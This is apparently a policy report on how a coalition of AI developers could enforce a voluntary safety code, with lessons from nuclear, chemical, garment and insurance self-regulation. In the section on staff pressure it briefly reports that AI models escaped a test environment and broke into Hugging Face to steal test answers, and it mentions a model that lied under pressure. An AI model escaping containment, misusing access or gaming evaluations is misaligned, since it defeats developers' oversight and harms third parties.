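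This case supports two opposite readings. INPO saw the trouble years before the shutdown, and its pressure helped to remove executives whom a regulator would have struggled to remove. But that pressure had failed for years while the plant kept running, and people living nearby could not see the ratings. INPO's advice gained real force only after the regulator issued an order. Rees concludes that INPO depended on the NRC's backing, since a utility that ignored its peers could expect the government to step in.

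Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, but it is unclear how much of this safety improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO. Most utilities were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would hurt its sales. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI would learn things that help Google compete, and the arrangement would invite antitrust challenges. Utilities also had insurers that required INPO membership and a regulator that could close a plant. A coalition could still copy INPO's closed meeting of chief executives, with independent evaluators doing the inspections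 and presenting results that contain no trade secrets.

| Kind of check | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The company | Everything | The company | The company |
| Inspection by other members (INPO) | All members, through dues | Plant, staff and records | INPO keeps the reports confidential | Nobody; chief executives hear the ratings |
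| Auditor hired by the company | The company | What the contract covers | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| METR at Anthropic | METR; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Internal data and staff, but Anthropic can decline requests | Anthropic, for non-public information | METR, with no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | A few models, selected tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce, but only on released models |

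### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the main American chemical trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow more than a hundred management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, and each company reported its own progress to the association. For many years, no outsider checked compliance, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the code.

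In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They used data from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of the code polluted more than comparable non-members. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

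Members might have been slower for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for which companies chose to join, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. Perhaps the code's good reputation reduced pressure from regulators and neighbours, although the data aren't enough to prove this.

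In a companion study of nearly 3,000 plants, the same two researchers estimated that membership did reduce accidents, by about three a year per 100 plants, or roughly 69%. The results probably differ because an explosion also hurts the plant's owner, while emissions mostly harm other people. If so, an AI code without penalties might help developers prevent failures that hurt themselves, such as the theft of a model, but it would do much less about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

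A code without penalties also attracts the companies with the most to hide, a problem called adverse selection. Joining takes them little effort because they don't plan to comply, and they gain the most from a better reputation. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared who joined four American trade-association programmes, including Responsible Care. Companies that polluted more tended to join programmes without explicit sanctions, while a believable threat of expulsion seemed to keep them away. Four programmes are too few to settle the matter, since they also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a long list of signatories is not good evidence that a code is working.

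From 2005, the association required members to be certified by independent auditors, who checked each member's headquarters and a sample of its sites every few years. The association also began to publish performance figures for individual companies. The two pollution studies use earlier data, so they can't show whether these changes worked.

The best indirect evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that has outside audits but few penalties. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others. Outside checks therefore probably help even without fines, although companies choose and pay their certifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did.

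### A ladder of sanctions

Penalties work best if they start small. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. They usually punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily. A light first penalty leaves room for honest mistakes, and the inspector is more likely to impose it. For an AI code, the steps might be:

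1. The auditor sends a private warning with a date for fixing the problem.
2. The company gets more frequent inspections and pays for them.
3. The auditor takes the matter to the company's independent directors, as INPO did.
4. The coalition publishes the breach and the company's reply.
5. The company loses a sum of money and, for a time, its member benefits.
6. The coalition expels the company, publishes its reasons and passes the evidence to the government.

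Penalties for late paperwork would start at the first step, while those for hiding a failed test or releasing a model that failed one would start at the fourth, because a private warning is too mild for a company that has deliberately deceived the others.

Expulsion is the heaviest sanction, but it turns a member that partly complies into a holdout, which makes everyone less safe, at least at first. In the earlier example, six labs that comply fully each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a disaster, for a total of 3.0%. If one of them cuts corners and its risk rises to 1%, the total rises to about 3.5%. If the others then expel it and its risk returns to the old 2%, the total rises to 4.4%. If it speeds up after being expelled and its risk reaches 5%, the total rises to 7.4%.

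Keeping the offending lab may be worse if the others notice that it went unpunished. If all six cut corners and reach 1% each, the total risk is 5.9%. Expulsion is worth it if it stops the rest from cutting corners and the expelled lab stays near 2%, but not if that lab speeds up and reaches 5%. The coalition can't know in advance how the labs will respond, which is a good reason to make the fifth step harsh enough that the sixth is rarely needed. A suspended company should lose the advantages of membership but keep its duties, including inspections.

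### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company can gain $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early, auditors catch one in five such breaches, and the company keeps the gain even when it is caught. A penalty F then costs the company 0.2 × F on average, so F must exceed $500 million to make the breach unprofitable. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught.

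If a company gains $100 million from a breach and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, a fine equal to the gain would cost it only $20 million on average and leave it $80 million ahead. If a company that is caught must also withdraw the model and give up what it earned, it keeps the $100 million only four times in five, and the fine needs to exceed $400 million to deter the breach. Better detection reduces the necessary fine more. If auditors catch half of all breaches, a fine just over $200 million is enough even when the company keeps its gain.

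Very large penalties also worry honest companies. If an auditor wrongly finds a breach in one case in fifty, a $500 million penalty costs a fully compliant member an average of $10 million a year, compared with $4 million for the $200 million penalty. Spending more on inspection is therefore better than raising the fine, as long as the extra inspections don't produce more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that companies weigh financial gains and losses rationally and that the odds of detection are known. Either assumption could be wrong. A developer that expects to build the world's most valuable product may consider $500 million a reasonable price for a head start. For that developer, a rule that keeps the failed model off the market matters more than any fine.

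### Deposits, contracts and arbitration

A company that owes a large penalty may prefer to leave the coalition without paying. Members can prevent this by putting deposits into an account that a neutral bank controls. They would receive the interest, and would get the deposit back if they left in good standing after a year's notice and a final inspection. If a developer could earn six percentage points more by investing the money in its own business, a $500 million deposit would cost it $30 million a year. Another reason to improve detection is that smaller deposits would then be enough, and a $200 million deposit would cost only $12 million a year.

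Forfeited money should go to safety research or a similar cause. If it went to the other members, they would profit from accusing a rival. Companies should be penalised for skipping tests or hiding results, not for launching early, because a fine for launching early would look like a cartel punishing a member.

The promise needs to be a contract, because a "morally binding" pledge gives nobody the right to collect. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than compensate, and a sum based on the odds of detection looks much like punishment. Drafters would have to tie the amount to the harm a breach does to the other members, such as lost trust and the cost of new tests, and part of the deposit might still be unenforceable. Requirements to retest or withdraw a model are easier to defend, because they only hold the company to what it promised.

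In binding arbitration, the parties agree to have independent arbitrators settle a dispute instead of a court, and to accept the decision as final. Arbitrators can have technical expertise and see confidential evidence. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in most countries will enforce their decisions, which would be useful for a code with members on several continents.

The clothing industry has enforced safety standards through independent inspections and the threat of lost business. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories. They paid for the programme according to how much they bought from Bangladesh,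 up to $500,000 a year each. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results. Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the agreement, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If the committee couldn't settle a dispute, either side could take it to arbitration. In 2016, the unions brought cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired in time. Both brands settled. One, whose name was kept secret under the terms, agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. By the end of the first five years, factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards identified in the first inspections.

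Binding terms did put some companies off. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up a rival programme that didn't let unions take brands to arbitration. But 200 brands signed, which shows that enforceable promises don't necessarily keep a coalition tiny, at least when a disaster is recent and the yearly fee is modest.

The unions are the part of this arrangement that an AI code is most likely to leave out. They didn't compete with the brands, and their members' lives depended on the repairs, so they had strong reason to bring a case. Rival developers might well prefer to overlook each other's breaches, expecting the same in return. A code should therefore give at least one outsider, such as the office that assigns the auditors or an organisation representing the developers' staff, the right to start arbitration.

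## Giving members benefits that outsiders do not get

A coalition can fine or suspend only the companies that have joined it. To bring in the others, it has to offer something they want. In the earlier example of six identical labs, member benefits and outside pressure together had to be worth at least 7 to each lab before all six would join and stay. A benefit counts towards that 7 only if the coalition can withhold it from labs that do not join.

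### The economics of clubs

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan set out a theory of goods that members share and outsiders can be kept from using. A swimming pool falls between clean air, which everyone breathes, and an apple, which only one person can eat. Many people can use the pool at once, but a fence keeps out those who don't pay. People who want a pool can form a club and share the cost. Each new member lowers the others' share but makes the pool more crowded, and eventually the crowding outweighs the saving.

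Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* applies this idea to voluntary environmental codes. A company pays to follow the code, the public gets cleaner air, and the company can use the club's good name. The code achieves something only if companies do more to earn that name than they would have done anyway.

### What the ISO 14001 certificate achieved

Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, the environmental standard from the previous section. The standard requires a facility to review its practices, write a plan, and put someone in charge of correcting problems. Setting this up and paying for an audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

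The researchers studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, of which 151 had the certificate by December 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as breaking air pollution rules. Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers corrected for that choice by estimating each facility's chance of joining from its size, emissions, inspections and earlier record.

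They concluded that certification cut the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 7% of the year, or 25 days. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 4 to 52 days based on the standard error. It also depends heavily on the correction. The uncorrected averages were 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a gap of about four days a year. These averages also conflict with the paper's own table, which gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities. Overall, the evidence that certification improved compliance is modest.

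Facilities that always obeyed the rules and those that always broke them were the least likely to join, while those with mixed records were more likely. Frequent inspections and better-educated neighbours also made joining more likely. In interviews, only one of three plant managers thought the certificate sent a message to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators took it as a sign of some commitment. The government probably paid the most attention to the certificate. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that it would still work if the law were weaker, which seriously limits how far their findings apply to AI, where there is much less law. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they found that members also polluted less on average, but that the value of the brand varied with policy and economic conditions.

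An AI coalition could offer at least five kinds of benefit. The ratings are judgements.

| Benefit | Can the coalition withhold it? | Worth to a holdout | Does withholding it add danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification mark | Yes | Low, unless buyers or regulators ask for it | No |
| Better shared reputation | No | Possibly large, but free | Not applicable |
| Threat and incident reports | Yes, until they leak | High if attackers are targeting its models | Yes |
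| Shared tests and safety tools | Partly, since staff and papers spread them | High for a careful lab, low for a careless one | Yes |
| Insurance | Yes | Low, unless law or customers require it | A little, if victims go unpaid |

### A certification mark

A coalition can register its mark as a trademark and stop other companies from using it. It can deny the mark to holdouts without depriving anyone of a safeguard. It would mislead customers if it granted the mark to a lab that fails the code. Most chatbot users would probably never look for the mark, but a hospital or bank choosing a model might. The mark would be far more valuable if a government bought only certified models.

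Potoski and Prakash point out that a mark does little to distinguish its holders once everyone has it. With only six developers, a coalition would reach that point quickly, but having nearly every lab certified could help it recruit the last one. When five labs have the mark, a customer learns much more from its absence than from its presence. The mark also needs real audits, because a scandal at one certified lab would make customers doubt the other certificates.

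### A reputation that the whole industry shares

After the Bhopal gas leak, the public became more suspicious of every chemical company. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much one company's accident hurt the others. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they then calculated how far each share price differed from its expected value five days after another company's accident.

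Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care's rules in late 1989, the loss was about 1.1%. After the launch, it was negligible. For an AI developer worth $500 billion, a 1.1% loss from a rival's accident would be $5.5 billion.

The improvement came from investors reacting less to accidents at members' plants. Barnett and King think openness was the reason, since members gave thousands of plant tours, briefed local officials and helped each other respond to emergencies. They found no sign that investors had forgotten Bhopal, although a before-and-after study of one industry can't rule out every other cause. Milder investor reactions are also weak evidence of better conduct, because Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but made members' pollution worse.

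Non-members' shares were as well protected as members' shares, so a company could benefit without joining. In the six-lab example, a better reputation is therefore part of the 3 that every lab gains when one complies, and doesn't count towards the 7 needed to recruit holdouts. Members do still have a reason to spend money on recruitment. Barnett and King found no clear improvement in how investors reacted to accidents at non-members, so a holdout's accident could still cost members billions.

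### Threat and incident reports

AI developers already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) listed six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. All the members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

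- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and corrupted training data
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members have shared. Members also use the Forum for commercial purposes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that they were using it to detect competitors that train models on the three companies' model outputs.

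Nobody currently has to accept a safety code to receive these warnings. Microsoft and Amazon get them without having signed the Accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but don't belong to the Forum. A coalition could share warnings only with developers that accept its code, but this would be a mistake for urgent warnings. If the members fix a jailbreak that helps people make a weapon and don't tell the holdouts, attackers will use a holdout's model instead.

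The Forum plans to do the opposite and try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In return, it could require any developer that receives reports to report its own incidents within, say, three days. This would demand much less than joining a code, and it would make the reports more useful to everyone. Some legal uncertainty remains, and in a May brief the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

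### Tests, tools and a safeguard that a careless lab could use

This choice is hardest for safety tools. Suppose a member invents a monitoring system that halves the yearly chance of disaster at any lab that installs it. As in the earlier risk example, four members each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and two holdouts each have a 2% chance.

| Who installs the safeguard | Total yearly risk |
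|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9% |
| The four members only | 4.9% |
| All six labs, with two still outside the code | 3.0% |
| All six labs, after both holdouts join the code to get it | 1.5% |

Withholding the safeguard from the holdouts adds about two percentage points to the total risk for every year they stay out. If withholding it persuades them to join, the total risk falls to 1.5%, which is lower than if they were given the safeguard without joining. Assuming that the two holdouts act together and would not join otherwise, withholding leads to a lower expected risk only if it has more than about a 57% chance of persuading them.

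The real chance is probably much lower. A lab that takes few precautions places little value on a safeguard, so it is unlikely to accept a whole code to get one. The labs that want it most are careful ones, many of which will already be members. Withholding safety knowledge therefore puts the least pressure on careless labs, where the lack of it is most dangerous.

A holdout might use the safeguard as an excuse to move faster. If both holdouts speed up until their risk is back at 2%, the total is 4.9%, the same as if the members had kept the safeguard to themselves. Sharing does harm only if the holdouts speed up more than that. The details could also help attackers or show rivals how to build stronger models. In that case, members can give the tool to other developers confidentially. The Forum already plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to release.

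A more serious objection is that nobody will pay to invent safeguards that everyone gets for free. Members could cover the cost through a common fund, as they might for auditors. Holdouts would still be free riding, but the fund would make them safer, and Barnett and King's results suggest that members benefit when their rivals are safer.

A coalition can reasonably withhold the services that come with a safeguard. Any lab would get the design and test instructions. Members would also get engineers to install the system, help adapting it to new models, and a vote on what the fund develops next. These benefits save time and money, so even a lab that cares little about safety has some reason to want them. If a holdout can't install an essential safeguard without help, the coalition should sell it that help at cost. This also reduces the legal risk of refusing to deal with a competitor.

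### Insurance

An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has good reason to prevent it. It can inspect the companies it insures, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore a safety code. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this works best for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the insured company's customers, because the market does little to punish companies for them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more developers need insurance.

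Part of the argument is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, but the developer has only $20 billion to lose. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected damage by $500 million a year. For society, the safeguard is well worth the money. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $100 million a year, so the developer doesn't install it.

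If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer would then spend $200 million on the safeguard to save $500 million. But it wouldn't buy this insurance by choice, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $200 million a year. So Trout thinks a law would have to require the insurance.

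American nuclear power has such a law. Operators must carry liability insurance, and under a 1975 amendment they must all contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's policy covers. The two together now provide about $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, the utilities also formed a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) to pay for replacement electricity during long shutdowns. It covered only members of INPO, the industry's inspection body, and INPO's ratings affected their premiums. Each utility therefore had a financial interest in how safely the others ran their plants. However, the liability law also limits the industry's total liability, so the operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

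Trout wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The arrangement could fail in several ways:

- **Careless customers.** Insured companies have less to lose from an accident. Unless the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for this, insurance makes things worse.
- **Competing insurers.** Insurers may charge too little, or ask few questions, in order to win customers. A single insurer avoids this problem but needs someone to supervise its prices.
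- **Box-ticking.** Some insurers have encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information that could be used against them in court.
- **Captive insurers.** A developer could set up an insurer that covers only itself, which spreads no risk and adds no independent check. Trout would not let these satisfy the law.
- **Unknown or enormous losses.** There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Six developers paying $1 billion each would need almost 17 years to collect $100 billion, and no payment could make up for the worst outcomes.

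Insurance is easy to withhold, and insurers enforce their rules by refusing to cover careless labs. But the offer of catastrophe cover will attract hardly any developers until a law or a large customer requires them to have it.

### The standards body that three developers are planning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may soon have an organisation that could offer some of these benefits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay.

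Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a provisional name, by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unknown. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who promoted the Accord only days later. 李 also reports that the membership terms are undecided and that the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

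The three companies took FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, as their model. The law requires most brokers to join FINRA, an advantage the companies can't copy. Members get permission to do business, and a broker that FINRA expels can lose its livelihood. A voluntary AI body could offer only a certificate, some technical help and perhaps cheaper audits.

Leaders of two of the companies have suggested stronger incentives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis wanted a federally overseen body whose voluntary reviews could become conditions for selling a model. Sam Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Access to models would matter a lot to a company that builds products on them, but much less to a holdout that trains its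 own. Access to markets would matter to both, but the coalition can't grant or refuse it without help from governments or large customers.

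## Pressing holdouts through staff, customers, investors and public rankings

A developer that doesn't want what a coalition offers may still worry about losing researchers, customers or its reputation. That worry can influence even a lab that cares little about safety. But the people applying the pressure usually know less than the company does, and some companies hardly depend on them.

### A demand that a company can meet

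Pressure works best when the company knows exactly what would end it. A company can answer a demand to "take safety seriously" with a press release, but a demand to publish a model's test results by 1 March is harder to dodge because anyone can check whether it has done so. For a safety code, the demand could be to sign the code, publish a missing report or give a particular auditor access.

In July 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's. Their only demand was that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. A chief executive can say yes or no to this demand, and a newspaper can list the answers. The meaning of "credibly" is less clear, however, and matching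 promises to pause raise the antitrust problem described earlier. A demand that labs admit a named auditor avoids both problems.

Press coverage can work the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. Publishing a policy requires little of a company, which probably helped. Journalists would find it harder to get a company to delay a model.

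### Staff

Employees can refuse to work, they know more about what their company is doing than almost any outsider, and they can act fast. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By early June, Google had said it would not renew the contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within five days.

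Both groups asked for one specific thing. But OpenAI's staff were defending a chief executive and the value of their own shares rather than a safety measure. Google's staff won, but only for a few years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among the developers that reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 28 July 2026 asked much less of the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) counted 1,273 signatories, including employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, so the petition had supporters inside two companies that later stayed out of the Accord.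 By 2 August, the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development. It didn't ask any company to slow down, so a chief executive could sign it without changing anything at the company. A policy expert who had talked to many signatories told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

Axios reported that the day after the petition appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The petition may have had little to do with his statement. Earlier that month, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

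The staff of one holdout could write a sharper petition by asking their employer to admit a named auditor by a fixed date and stating how many of them would refuse to work on a model the auditor hadn't seen.

Staff pressure is least likely at the careless companies that most need it, because people who worry about safety tend to avoid or leave them, and their replacements worry less. Staff may also lose bargaining power as AI does more of their work. According to Nolan, Anthropic argued in June that its models already wrote the large majority of code added to its codebase.

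### Rival researchers and xAI

Researchers can also put pressure on companies they don't work for. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the report on tests and risks that developers usually publish with a new model. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, xAI had promised to be open about its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that other labs, including China's DeepSeek, normally publish such reports (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*).

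About five weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which listed the tests and included some uncomfortable results. Without its safeguards, the model scored 60% to 71% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the version sold to businesses lied 43% of the time. xAI (2025) also issued a risk management framework that day, having missed its own May deadline.

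The criticism probably helped, since xAI produced the missing card after critics pointed it out. But EU law may also have contributed. EU rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, xAI had recently signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, and the card mentions customers in the EU. California's SB 53 is an even more likely explanation for the next framework, which xAI (2025) dated 31 December 2025, the day before that law took effect.

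xAI has kept publishing, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April. It is less clear that the documents made its models safer. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the August framework reduced risk very little. The December version cited best practices from the Frontier Model Forum next to two general standards for managing AI risk. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) cites only the two standards in the corresponding sentence. Rival researchers could see that a document was missing, but they have much less power over practices they can't see.

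### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who press for safety can lose their jobs, and outsiders may be unable to tell why. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang, a programme manager, coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used, according to a letter from the three described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

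Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said a manager had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had needed access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three also used the letter to deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

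OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with METR. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators.

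OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had done, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. One of the letter's warnings, that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

Whoever is right, remaining employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong may decide that it is safer to tell METR nothing. A code could include a written list of what employees may tell an auditor, require the company to give written reasons when it dismisses someone over such contact, and allow an appeal to a person outside the company. The company could still dismiss people who leak its secrets.

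### The AI Safety Index

A public ranking lets people compare developers without reading every safety report. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. It also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

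| Developer | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

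Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the ranks exaggerate Meta's progress. In December, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D (worth 1.0). The other three have since fallen below 0.9, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.0.

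The institute is not neutral either. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in an area equally, each of these two would be worth about 0.07 points overall, far too little to explain xAI's fall. But they make it easier for a company with a bad grade to dismiss the index as partisan.

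A more serious problem is that the index relies on what companies disclose. The institute can't verify their claims, and it couldn't assess how well they protect their model weights. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, even if its models are no safer.

There is no good public evidence that any company has changed its conduct because of a grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had answered it. But answering a survey takes little effort, and xAI has stopped answering. Meta expanded its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the law may explain the improvement. The four top-ranked developers have also weakened their promises to pause.

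The index's specific recommendations to each company do make a test possible. For example, it recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did this without a law requiring it, and board minutes or former employees confirmed that the grade was discussed when the decision was made, that would be decent evidence that the index influenced the company. The institute could also publish a randomly chosen half of its recommendations, hold back the rest until the next edition, and compare how many from each half the companies adopted. The July index contains about thirty recommendations, so only a large effect would be detectable.

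### Customers

Customers can buy elsewhere, but they need a specific demand to make. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A code's certification mark would be more useful because a buyer can write it into a contract. The contract could require the supplier to stay certified and to report a failed audit within three days. If the certificate lapsed, the buyer could leave without paying a penalty.

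Suppose joining the code would cost a holdout $300 million a year, and it makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of business sales. Joining would pay off only if the holdout expected to lose at least $750 million of sales a year by staying out. If only a third of the buyers who ask for a certificate would switch, buyers worth $2.25 billion would have to ask. That would probably take several large banks, hospital groups and software companies, each deciding independently, because an organised boycott carries legal risks.

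Contracts often last a year or more, so pressure from customers builds slowly. Customers also worry more about leaks and outages that would hurt them than about disasters that would mostly hurt other people. They have the least influence over a developer whose models anyone can download and run without signing a contract.

Campaigners can influence an industry by putting pressure on one large buyer. In 1997, for example, the Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, began protesting against Home Depot, then the world's largest lumber retailer, for selling wood from old-growth forests. In August 1999, Home Depot promised to stop buying wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. Other retailers, including Lowe's, soon announced similar policies.

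Home Depot was a good target because it had hundreds of stores where people could protest, and it could change suppliers more easily than a logging company could change how it managed forests. The demand was also practical, because the Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, already certified wood. An AI coalition would likewise need a working certificate before asking a phone maker or a bank to require one.

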